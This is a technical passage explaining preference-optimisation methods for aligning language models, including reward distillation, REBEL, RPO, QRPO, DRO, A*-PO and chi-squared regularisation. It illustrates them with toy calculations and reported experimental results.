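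The gap IPO produces between two responses also depends on where the competing responses come from. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution μ. For example, two responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2 and 4 win 88% and 98% of the time against competitors with a reward of 0, a difference of 10 percentage points. Against competitors with a reward of 3, they win 27% and 73% of the time, a difference of 46 points. IPO therefore pushes the same two responses much further apart when the competitors are stronger.

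### Targets from a reward model

If a reward model has scored both responses, the difference between the scores can serve as the target. Fisch and colleagues call this reward distillation. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

L = (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − m₁₂)²,

where m₁₂ is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. As in DPO, β log Z(x) cancels. The responses need no preference label, and swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so developers can use any number of unlabelled pairs. They can compute the scores once before training starts, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

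Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimising this loss also maximises the shared objective, if the data cover every prompt and every pair of possible responses. The rewards must be finite but need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Any finite reward gives a finite target, which rules out the extreme solutions that DPO allows. But the reward model learns from the same finite set of comparisons, and if it fitted unanimous pairs perfectly, its reward gaps would also grow without limit. Separating the two steps lets developers regularise the reward model, or stop its training early, without also restricting the policy.

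Two other groups independently proposed the same loss in 2024. Xin Mao, Feng-Lin Li and colleagues used it offline under the name value-based calibration, measuring change from the supervised fine-tuned model. Zhaolin Gao, Jonathan Chang and colleagues used it online in an algorithm called REBEL. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a reward model scores them, and the loss measures change from that round's starting policy rather than from the original reference model.

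Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, object to REBEL's moving starting point. The exact solution of one round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and normalises. After K rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x,y)/β),

which is the solution of the shared objective with β divided by K. In the toy example, B has a probability of 54% after one round, 90% after three and 98% after five. With enough rounds, the policy gives only the highest-scoring response.

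Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim. REBEL's designers wanted to maximise reward, and they prove that the average reward approaches its maximum as the rounds continue. Kim and colleagues want the policy that the original penalty defines, which the later rounds overshoot. The overshoot would be less worrying with a perfect reward model, but each round also multiplies the effect of a flawed model's errors.

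Kim and colleagues suggest two corrections. The first measures change from the original reference model in every round. The second keeps the moving starting point but subtracts the implicit reward the policy has already gained. If the first round has brought the toy policy to P, the implicit gap between B and A is already 1, so the remaining target is zero and the second round changes nothing. With full subtraction, the two corrections are equivalent under the squared loss, but Kim and colleagues treat the amount to subtract as a setting to tune.

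### Several reward models and biased data

A policy that matches a reward model's gaps also learns the model's mistakes. Fisch and colleagues address this with a pessimistic version that uses a set of plausible reward models. For each one, they take the policy's average reward, subtract the reference model's average reward and the usual KL penalty, and maximise the lowest of the results. The set may contain no good reward model if it is too small, but if it is too large, almost any change scores badly under at least one model and the policy hardly changes.

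If π_i is the optimal policy for reward model i, the best result under that reward model alone is β KL(π_ref ‖ π_i). The pessimistic solution to the worst-case problem is the π_i with the smallest such divergence. This holds only if the set of reward models also contains averages of its members. For example, if there are only two reward models and they rank a pair in opposite ways by the same amount, the safest policy is the reference model, which is optimal for their average but for neither one alone.

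In training, Fisch and colleagues minimise

min_i L(r_i) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where L(r_i) is the distillation loss for reward model i. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the shared objective, so it averages over responses from the reference model. It is 0.12 for policy P and 1.27 for policy Q. The added term therefore separates the two policies that the gap between A and B cannot, as long as the samples used to estimate it include C.

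To test the method on biased data, they used TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could measure results against a known standard. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The sets in which shorter summaries usually won were the hardest, since their length bias was opposite to the oracle's.

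All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every version with distillation earned a significantly higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the reversed KL term to ordinary DPO gave no benefit over the distillation methods, so much of the gain seems to come from the distillation targets.

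The success of the five reward models depended on knowing the bias in advance. Fisch and colleagues trained each one on a subset with a different share of pairs favouring longer summaries. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on data favouring long ones. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. This shows that a varied ensemble can correct a bias developers have identified, which is easier than correcting one they have not noticed.

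On data without an added bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with a Gemini model as judge, the policy trained on several reward models beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, it won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. The policy distilled from one reward model won and lost equally often against DPO, at 48.2% each.

### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

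IPO and reward distillation both use a squared distance, but other distances are possible. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA define Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) as a general loss,

D[ r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ‖ η(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward without the Z(x) term, D is a measure of distance and η scales the explicit rewards. NVIDIA had first used the method in training its model Nemotron-4 340B, with fixed pairs of responses and a distance based on KL divergence.

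Write a for the implicit gap and b for the scaled explicit gap. Sun and colleagues consider two distances for pairs:

- squared distance: ½(a − b)²;
- Bernoulli KL: σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))).

The second distance converts each gap into a Bradley-Terry choice probability and takes the KL divergence between the two Bernoulli distributions. Both distances are zero only when a equals b, but their gradients with respect to the margin differ greatly in size. The gradient is b − a for the squared distance and σ(b) − σ(a) for the Bernoulli KL.

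| Implicit gap a | Target b | Pull, squared distance | Pull, Bernoulli KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.007 |

With the squared distance, one extreme score from the reward model can dominate a batch. The Bernoulli KL limits the effect of any single pair but hardly distinguishes a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, because both correspond to near-certain choices.

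Several earlier methods follow from particular choices of the target b. If b is infinite, σ(b) is 1 and the second term of the Bernoulli KL vanishes, leaving −log σ(a), the DPO loss. In this framework, DPO treats every preferred response as infinitely better than the rejected one. A constant b = log(c/(1 − c)) gives conservative DPO, which assumes that each label is right with probability c. At c = 0.9, the target is 2.2. The squared distance gives IPO, up to a constant factor, when b = ½, and reward distillation when b comes from a reward model.

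Under the squared distance, doubling η has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so there is no need to tune both. Under the Bernoulli KL, η also sets how certain the target probabilities are. When η is very large, nearly every target is close to 0 or 1, and the loss approaches the DPO loss with labels taken from the reward model's ranking. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 in their offline experiments.

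For more than two responses, the Bernoulli KL becomes the InfoNCA loss described earlier, with η in place of 1/α, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy.

### From squared distance to REINFORCE

The squared distance for several responses connects this family to reinforcement learning. For K responses to one prompt, let

d_k = β log(π(y_k|x)/π_ref(y_k|x)) − r(x,y_k)

be the implicit reward minus the explicit one, with η set to 1. Now subtract from each d_k the average over the other K − 1 responses:

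e_k = d_k − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} d_j.

Any constant shared by all the responses, including β log Z(x), disappears in this subtraction. The loss is ½ Σ_k e_k².

To find the gradient, consider a small change in the implicit reward of response k. It changes e_k by the full amount and each of the other e_j by −1/(K − 1) of it. The derivative is therefore

e_k − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} e_j = (K/(K − 1)) e_k,

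because all the e's add up to zero, so those other than e_k add up to −e_k. The implicit reward depends on the model's parameters through β log π(y_k|x). A step that lowers the loss thus moves the parameters in the direction

(βK/(K − 1)) Σ_k (R_k − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} R_j) ∇log π(y_k|x),

where R_k = −d_k = r(x,y_k) − β log(π(y_k|x)/π_ref(y_k|x)) is the reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model.

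This update is the same as REINFORCE leave-one-out, up to a constant factor. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 that changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The leave-one-out version first subtracts the average reward of the other responses. For the two updates to match, the responses must come from the current policy, and the gradient must treat them as fixed once sampled. On a fixed dataset, the loss has the same formula, but its steps no longer follow the gradient of the shared objective.

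In the toy example, R is 0.416 for all three responses under policy P, so each sampled response matches the average of the others and the update is zero. Under policy Q, R is 2.72 for A and B and −1.12 for C. Sampling A and B still produces no update, but sampling B and C pushes B up and C down.

### Wider coverage of responses

Training on the reward gap between A and B therefore stops the margin at the right size but does not determine the pair's total probability. Fisch and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis of a single pair. The table shows how the squared distance changes when the data include pairs with C.

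| Pair | Explicit gap | Implicit gap under P | Distance under P | Implicit gap under Q | Distance under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.84 | 7.37 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.84 | 7.37 |

Adding either pair that includes C rules out Q. In general, if a set of pairs links all possible responses to one another, the gaps determine the ratio between any two probabilities. Because the probabilities must add to one, these ratios determine the whole policy. Linking n responses takes at least n − 1 pairs, so three responses need two.

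A reward model makes such pairs much cheaper to add, because it can score C without an annotator. But the policy then depends on that score being right. If the reward model mistakenly gave C the reward of 3 considered earlier, the policy would learn to answer with C most of the time. A reward model is most likely to make such mistakes on text unlike its training data, which is often the text a fixed preference dataset leaves out.

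No dataset can link all the responses a real model might give, so training must rely on the network to generalise from a small sample. Sampling from the policy helps choose that sample, but, as with ConSPO, only if a group contains different responses to compare. Under policy Q, a group of four would contain both C and another response only 28% of the time.

Kim and colleagues define coverage more formally. They describe responses by numerical features and compare how much these vary under the sampling policy and under the target policy. The coverage coefficient is the smallest factor by which the sampling policy's variance must be multiplied to be at least as large as the target's in every direction. A lower coefficient means better coverage. If the data contain only A and B, and C has a feature of its own, the data have no variance in C's direction, so no finite factor is large enough.

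They prove that offline preference learning can need a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by ε², where ε is the permitted error in the policy's parameters. In online DPO, coverage is still poor in the first rounds, but each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch of responses is more informative. The number of samples it needs therefore has one term that multiplies the coverage coefficient by a factor that grows only with log(1/ε), and a separate term in 1/ε² that doesn't contain the coefficient. The theory suggests using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

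The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, exact feedback and a policy whose scores are linear in known features. It also requires a first batch large enough to make up for the initial lack of coverage. Online sampling does not remove the need for this large batch if the starting model almost never produces a good response.

Reward gaps have another advantage over preference labels in this theory, because they contain no random disagreement. In the linear setting, a finite number of sufficiently varied scored pairs recovers the target policy exactly, without repeated rounds. For more general models, Kim and colleagues prove that the error can fall in proportion to 1/n with n pairs, rather than 1/√n. The target policy in these results is the optimal one for the reward model's scores, so adding pairs does not correct errors in those scores.

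## Giving each response its own reward target

A loss on reward gaps fixes the ratios between responses, so it determines the whole policy only if the pairs link every possible response. Pointwise regression does without pairs. It takes the solution of the shared objective one response at a time and trains the policy to satisfy

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The left side is the implicit reward, the right side is the response's target, and the loss is the squared difference between them. In the example with three responses, policy P meets every target, with implicit rewards of −0.42 for A and C and 0.58 for B. Under policy Q, A and B are each a tenth as probable as they should be, so both implicit rewards are 2.30 below target and each squared error is 5.30. This loss can therefore distinguish P from Q on a dataset containing only A and B, which no loss on the margin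 could do.

The extra information comes from Z(x), which depends on the reward of C. If the value used for β log Z is 0.5 too high, the fitted probabilities of A and B fall to 0.160 and 0.326, and C gets the remaining 0.514. If it is 0.5 too low, the targets for A and B require a total probability of 1.32, which is impossible. In general, an error in β log Z changes the fitted probability of every response in the data by a factor of exp(error/β), which is 148 for an error of 0.5 at β = 0.1.

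### Why sampling rarely gives a usable estimate

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so the obvious approach is to sample some responses, score them and take the average. Matrenok and colleagues work out how well this would do if the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With n samples, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is

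√((exp(1/β²) − 1) / n).

For an error of 10%, this formula requires 172 samples at β = 1 and about 5,400 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues say that even a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. Their formula gives e¹⁰⁰, which is closer to 10⁴³, but neither number of samples is feasible.

At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) grows so fast that its average depends mainly on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean reward. The reference model would produce a response that good about once in 10²³ attempts. The true value of β log Z is 5, but an estimate from eight samples usually comes out near 1.2, a little below the best reward among the eight, so every target would be almost 4 too high.

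These numbers assume that the normal curve continues far beyond any reward anyone will observe. A reward with an upper limit is easier to handle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) can't exceed about 22,000 at β = 0.1, though rare high rewards can still dominate the average.

### Replacing the reward with its rank

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that Z has a known value. For each training response, it computes q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt whose reward is no higher. If rewards vary continuously, a tenth of the reference responses fall in each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1. The distribution of q is therefore uniform for every prompt and every reward model, and the average becomes a simple integral:

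Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for a single response is then

(q − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))².

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77. A response must rank above the 77th percentile of the reference model's responses to gain probability, and the best possible response becomes about ten times as probable. The table gives the factor by which each response's probability should change, and the same factor for best-of-11 sampling, which draws 11 responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

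| Quantile q | QRPO at β = 0.1 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If the reward were log q instead of q, the optimal policy would exactly match the distribution of best-of-N sampling, with N = 1/β + 1. Near the top of the scale, log q is close to q − 1, which has the same optimal policy as q because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change that policy. QRPO therefore trains a model to give in one attempt roughly what the reference model would give as its best of several. In preliminary experiments, log q worked slightly worse than q.

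For small β, a response's probability can increase by a factor of at most about 1/β, whatever the original reward scale. A given β therefore has much the same effect with a chat reward model as with a set of programming tests.

QRPO came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, which also released the open Apertus language models in 2025. According to the Apertus model card, post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by alignment with QRPO.

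### Which responses should lose probability

QRPO gives each response a definite target, whereas DPO's loss doesn't specify how far the preferred response's probability may fall. For most responses the QRPO target is below zero, so a fall in a preferred response's probability can be intended. To gain probability, a response must be above the 77th percentile at β = 0.1, about the 95th at β = 0.01 and the 99th at β = 0.001. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on the reference model's own responses, the average probability of those responses fell at every β they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

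They also trained on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as the threshold of 0.77 predicts. At β = 0.01 and below, both lost probability, as the targets also require.

A fall in probability can cause problems even when it follows the targets. At β = 0.01, the lost probability should go to responses in the top 5%, but the data may contain few or none of these, so the network has to generalise to them. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat result at β = 0.0003, where only the top 0.25% of responses should gain probability. They found that models trained with small values of β improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. They attribute this to uncontrolled shifts of probability and consider such settings unsuitable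 for general-purpose models.

Pointwise regression therefore prevents failures like policy Q's, where the probabilities of seen responses fall much further than their rewards justify. But like PRO's hyper response, it gives little control over how the remaining probability is divided.

### What ranks leave out

Using ranks also changes the goal of training. A response that narrowly beats all the reference responses gets the same q as one that beats them by a wide margin, so the policy learns to do well relative to the reference model's usual output, regardless of the size of the improvement. This helps when the reward model's scale is arbitrary. When the size of the reward means something, such as money saved or tests passed, ranking discards information that the original objective would use. Matrenok and colleagues allow for this by applying a further function to q, and Z remains a one-dimensional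 integral. A suitable function can, for example, give the rewards a normal distribution, but it can't recover differences between prompts that the ranking has removed.

Ranks also become less informative as the policy improves, because nearly all its responses eventually score higher than the reference model's. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in several rounds and updating the reference model after each, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. They argue that N rounds at a given β are equivalent to one round at β/N, as with REBEL.

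That equivalence requires a fixed reward function, but the quantiles change with the reference model. One round at β = 0.1 makes the best response about ten times as probable. A second round, with ranks recomputed against the new policy, raises the total factor to about 100, whereas a single round at β = 0.05 gives a factor of only 20. Repeated rounds of QRPO therefore concentrate probability on the top responses much faster than the argument implies.

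The values of q also aren't uniformly distributed when rewards take only a few values. In the toy example, 70% of reference responses score 0, so q is 0.7 for A and C and 1 for B. With β at 1, the formula for continuous rewards gives log Z = 0.54, which makes all three targets positive, although three probabilities that add to one can't all rise. Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate how often each reward value occurs and compute Z from those frequencies. Here that gives log Z = 0.80 and a policy whose probabilities add to one.

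In this policy, however, B's probability is only 0.37, compared with 0.54 under P. With right-or-wrong rewards, the gap in q between a right and a wrong answer equals the share of right answers, so it shrinks as right answers become rarer. At β = 0.1, the success rate would rise to 99% on a question that the reference model solves half the time, but only to 8% on one that it solves 5% of the time. With the original rewards of 0 and 1, both rates would exceed 99%. Simple ranking is therefore a poor choice for hard questions with pass-or-fail grading. In their programming experiment, Matrenok and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the reward and treated it as continuous.

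### How many reference responses QRPO needs

QRPO still has to estimate each response's rank, q, from samples, but this is far easier than estimating Z. With n reference responses, the typical error in q is √(q(1 − q)/n), which doesn't depend on β and can't exceed 0.5. Near the threshold of 0.77, ten reference responses give an error of about 0.13. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an error of 1.3 in the target log ratio, or a factor of nearly four in probability. Individual targets are therefore noisy, although errors on different prompts tend to average out.

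With a single reference response, q is either 0 or 1, and the data consist of one comparison per training response, as in a preference dataset. But at β = 0.1, the loss sets a target log ratio of +2.3 if the response wins and −7.7 if it loses, whereas a pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' log ratios.

Matrenok and colleagues tested how the number of reference responses affects performance, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, performance rose steadily with the number of reference responses. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses gave nearly the full benefit, because most of the training responses beat nearly everything the reference model wrote and further samples added little information. At β = 0.1, training on the model's own responses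 gave better results than training on the stronger model's, even with relatively few reference responses. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall, and training on the model's own responses needed many reference responses to come close.

Developers can sample all the reference responses before training begins and reuse them as training data. In the main experiments, on chat and programming, Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt.

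### Learning the constant with a second network

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, keep the original reward and train a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), was designed for data such as a user's thumbs up or down, with one response per prompt and no pairs. It trains the policy and V together to reduce

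½ (r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))².

The optimal policy and the true β log Z are provably the only solution if the training data cover every response the reference model can generate. The two networks need no explicit link during training, because only the true β log Z makes the policy's probabilities add to one.

In the toy example, if the data contain only A and B, and V can take any value, setting V to 2.72 gives policy Q a loss of zero. For any two responses, the best V reduces the DRO loss to the squared distance between their explicit and implicit reward gaps, up to a constant factor. With one response per prompt, a completely flexible V could fit any policy perfectly. DRO therefore works only because one network has to predict V for many prompts and can't fit each separately.

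Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, with PaLM 2 as the judge. They compared it with KTO, which uses the same Z for every prompt in a batch. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. KTO did best at the largest of the three β values they tried, so an even larger value might have narrowed the gap.

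They also tested simpler versions of DRO on the smaller model. The full version beat the supervised starting model 76.6% of the time after a short training run. Using a single value of V for a whole batch, instead of one for each prompt, reduced this to 72.1%, and reading V from the policy network instead of a separate network reduced it to 55.5%. The single-value version still scored higher than KTO's best result of 67.5%, so the treatment of Z explains only part of DRO's lead.

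Matrenok and colleagues object that training two networks together gives up the simplicity that makes offline methods attractive. They did not compare QRPO with DRO, partly because DRO has no open implementation. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) objects instead that DRO can't make efficient use of rewards for individual reasoning steps, because it treats a whole response as one action.

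### Rough estimates in online training

A wrong constant does less damage when the responses come from the current policy. In the gradient of the pointwise loss, the constant multiplies ∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy, so the constant affects only the noise in the update. On a fixed dataset the average is generally not zero, and the same error pushes the probabilities of all the responses in the data up or down together. Richemond and colleagues make this point to explain why V does more than reduce noise, the usual role of a baseline. The same point explains how online methods can succeed with crude estimates of Z.

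Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, used one of the simplest estimates. Its developers sampled several responses per question from the current policy and trained with the loss

(r(x,y) − r̄ − β log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)))²,

where r̄ is the average reward of those responses and π_t is the policy at the start of the round. The average r̄ takes the place of β log Z. The two become equal as β grows, but for any finite β the average is the smaller one unless all the rewards are the same. In the toy example, it is 0.30 instead of 0.416. The targets then add up to a total probability of 1.12, so no policy can meet them all, and the best fit gives B a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.54.

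The difference is much larger when β is small and right answers are rare. The table shows what one round would do at β = 0.1 with rewards of 0 and 1, if training found the best possible fit.

| Success rate before | After, with the exact constant | After, with the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a method of this kind and also finds that it makes more cautious updates, especially when the model solves few of the problems. The paper considers this useful because large systems often save time by reusing answers from an older version of the policy, which can destabilise training.

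In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate the constant, β log Z, before training. Their method, A*-PO, samples eight answers to each question from the reference model and computes the estimate from their rewards. It then trains on one new answer per question from the current policy, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers.

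The estimate is much more reliable with right-or-wrong rewards than in the example with normally distributed rewards. Since exp(r/β) takes only two values, estimating Z amounts to estimating the reference model's success rate. The estimate is inaccurate when none of the eight samples is right, which happens 66% of the time at a success rate of 5%. The estimate of β log Z is then 0, although at β = 0.1 the true value is 0.70. Brantley and colleagues suggest dropping such questions. In one test, this cut training time by 28% and slightly improved accuracy, but the model never trains on many of the hardest questions.

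In practice, A*-PO differs greatly from the equation it is based on. Brantley and colleagues use a β of 0.5 to estimate the constant and a β of 0.001 in the loss. If one of the eight reference answers was right, the estimated constant is 0.29, and the target for a right answer is a log ratio of about 700. With β at 0.001 in both places, the target would be log 8, or 2.1, because right answers as a group can become at most eight times as probable. The policy can't get close to a target of 700, so the update behaves like REINFORCE with a fixed baseline and a very weak penalty. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether fitting exact pointwise targets works.

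The experiments compared A*-PO with three other online methods on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 62.8 before training. The hours for A*-PO include the initial sampling.

| Method | Training time (hours) | KL divergence from the reference model | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
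| GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

A*-PO's time saving is clearer than its accuracy gain. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a score near 75 has a standard error of about two points, and on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters A*-PO scored about the same as GRPO. GRPO also used only two answers per question, which makes its group average very noisy. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes much longer solutions, A*-PO took 49 hours and averaged 21.6 on four sets of competition problems, while GRPO took 90 hours and averaged 21.0.

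With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved as the number of reference answers used for the initial estimate rose from one to eight and then levelled off. It also improved as the β used for the estimate fell from infinity, where the constant equals the average reward, toward 1/8. A smaller β raises the constant toward the success rate that the policy might reach after training, so the constant is probably a better baseline as the policy improves.

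## Limits on divergence and on the margin

Explicit reward targets apply to the responses in the training data and restrict the rest of the policy only indirectly. Many papers use the word "constraint", but for limits on three different quantities. A divergence constraint penalises movement of the whole policy away from the reference model. A margin constraint sets how much higher the preferred response's reward must be than the rejected one's within a pair, as SimPO's γ does. A cost constraint limits some other quantity, such as how unsafe the policy's answers are on average.

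In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised reward for one group of people while keeping the average reward for a second group above a minimum. In the example with three responses, suppose the second group gives a reward of 1 to any answer that mentions Mars by name, which includes A and C but not B.

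| Quantity | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Margin of B over A, with β at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward from the second group | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Policy Q, which gives the irrelevant response C 92% of the time, meets any margin requirement that P meets. It also satisfies the second group better than P does. Of these criteria, Q does worse than P only on divergence.

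### β and the distance from the reference model

In the shared objective, β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence. The policy can still diverge further whenever the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty, so doubling every reward at the same β gives a larger divergence. Online training at least computes this penalty on the policy's own samples, so a shift toward C would raise the penalty as soon as C began to appear in them.

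An offline contrastive loss uses β only to convert log-probability ratios into a margin, and it computes those ratios only for the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't compute the divergence. When every label favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. A margin of 3, where DPO's weight on a pair has dropped to 0.05, corresponds to a log ratio of 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore usually makes the policy change less, but developers who want to keep the divergence below some value have to sample from the policy and measure it.

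### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even a KL penalty that works as intended is too weak. Their concern is a reward model, explicit or implicit, that is wrong about responses it has rarely seen. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which up to a constant shift and scale is

C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

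with y sampled from the policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. For a response that has become 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000.

The ratio is the right quantity to control because it limits how large a reward model's error can be on the policy's responses, given its error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is at most the square root of the product of C(π) and the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 about a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 samples, and right about everything else. Its mean squared error is then only 0.001. A policy that always gives that response has C(π) = 1,000, so both the bound and the actual average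 error are 1.

With both penalties in the objective, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β φ(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z.

Huang and colleagues substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO. The resulting loss, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO with φ and clips the margin to a fixed range. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes the substitution fail.

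For large probability ratios z, φ grows roughly in proportion to z, so the reward gap needed to reach a given ratio does too. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as probable as under the reference model when both penalties apply, whereas the limit under a KL penalty alone is about exp(R/β). For example, a reward model might mistakenly give a reward of 1 to a response with a reference probability of 0.001, and 0 to everything else. With β at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum produces that response 96% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the optimum with both penalties.

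The same caution applies when a rare response's high reward is correct, so the policy can't make much use of a rare response that really is better. In the toy example, with β at 1, the optimal probability of B falls from 0.538 to 0.409.

The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With n preference pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

V exp(2R) √(C(π′) log(|Π|/δ) / n),

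where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, δ is the permitted chance of failure and V limits the size of the implicit reward gaps. Only the coverage of π′ itself appears in the bound. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, including the reference model, for which C is 1. Existing bounds for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

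The guarantee has four demanding conditions: preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy, the implicit rewards must be bounded, and both responses in every pair must be independent samples from the reference model. Choosing the best β requires knowing C(π′) in advance, although a default setting gives a somewhat weaker bound for all comparison policies at once. The factor exp(2R) is already about 400 at R = 3, so the theorem is much more useful for understanding how the error scales than for estimating how many pairs a developer needs.

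The sampling condition matters most in the toy example. If the data contain only A and B, with the 27% disagreement that their rewards imply, the χPO loss reaches its minimum whenever φ for B exceeds φ for A by 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.029, 0.054 and 0.917 has this difference and is almost identical to Q. If pairs came from the reference model, as the theorem requires, C would appear in 51% of them and this policy would not minimise the loss.

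Huang and colleagues also examine a popular alternative, which adds a supervised term on responses from the reference model to the DPO loss. The reversed KL term that Fisch and colleagues use has the same effect as this supervised term. Huang and colleagues prove that this approach does not give a comparable guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which does not hold for neural networks.

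### Other divergences

DPO's derivation also works for a family of penalties based on f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that if f′ is undefined at zero, the optimal policy satisfies r = β f′(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Replacing the logarithm in DPO with f′ gives a method called f-DPO.

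The choice of f determines how much reward it takes to change a response's probability. The table gives the reward gap, in multiples of β, at which the optimal policy makes one response ten times as probable, or a tenth as probable, while the probability of another stays the same.

| Penalty | f′(z), up to a constant | Gap for ten times | Gap for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log z | 2.3 | 2.3 |
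| Chi-squared plus KL, as in χPO | z + log z | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/z | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2z/(1 + z)) | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The reversed KL divergence heavily penalises taking probability away from responses that are likely under the reference model, but only lightly penalises adding probability to unlikely ones. This helps to preserve variety but gives little protection against overrated responses. The chi-squared term does the opposite. With any of these functions, a single preference pair does not determine the total probability of its two responses.

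### Rare responses with the wrong label

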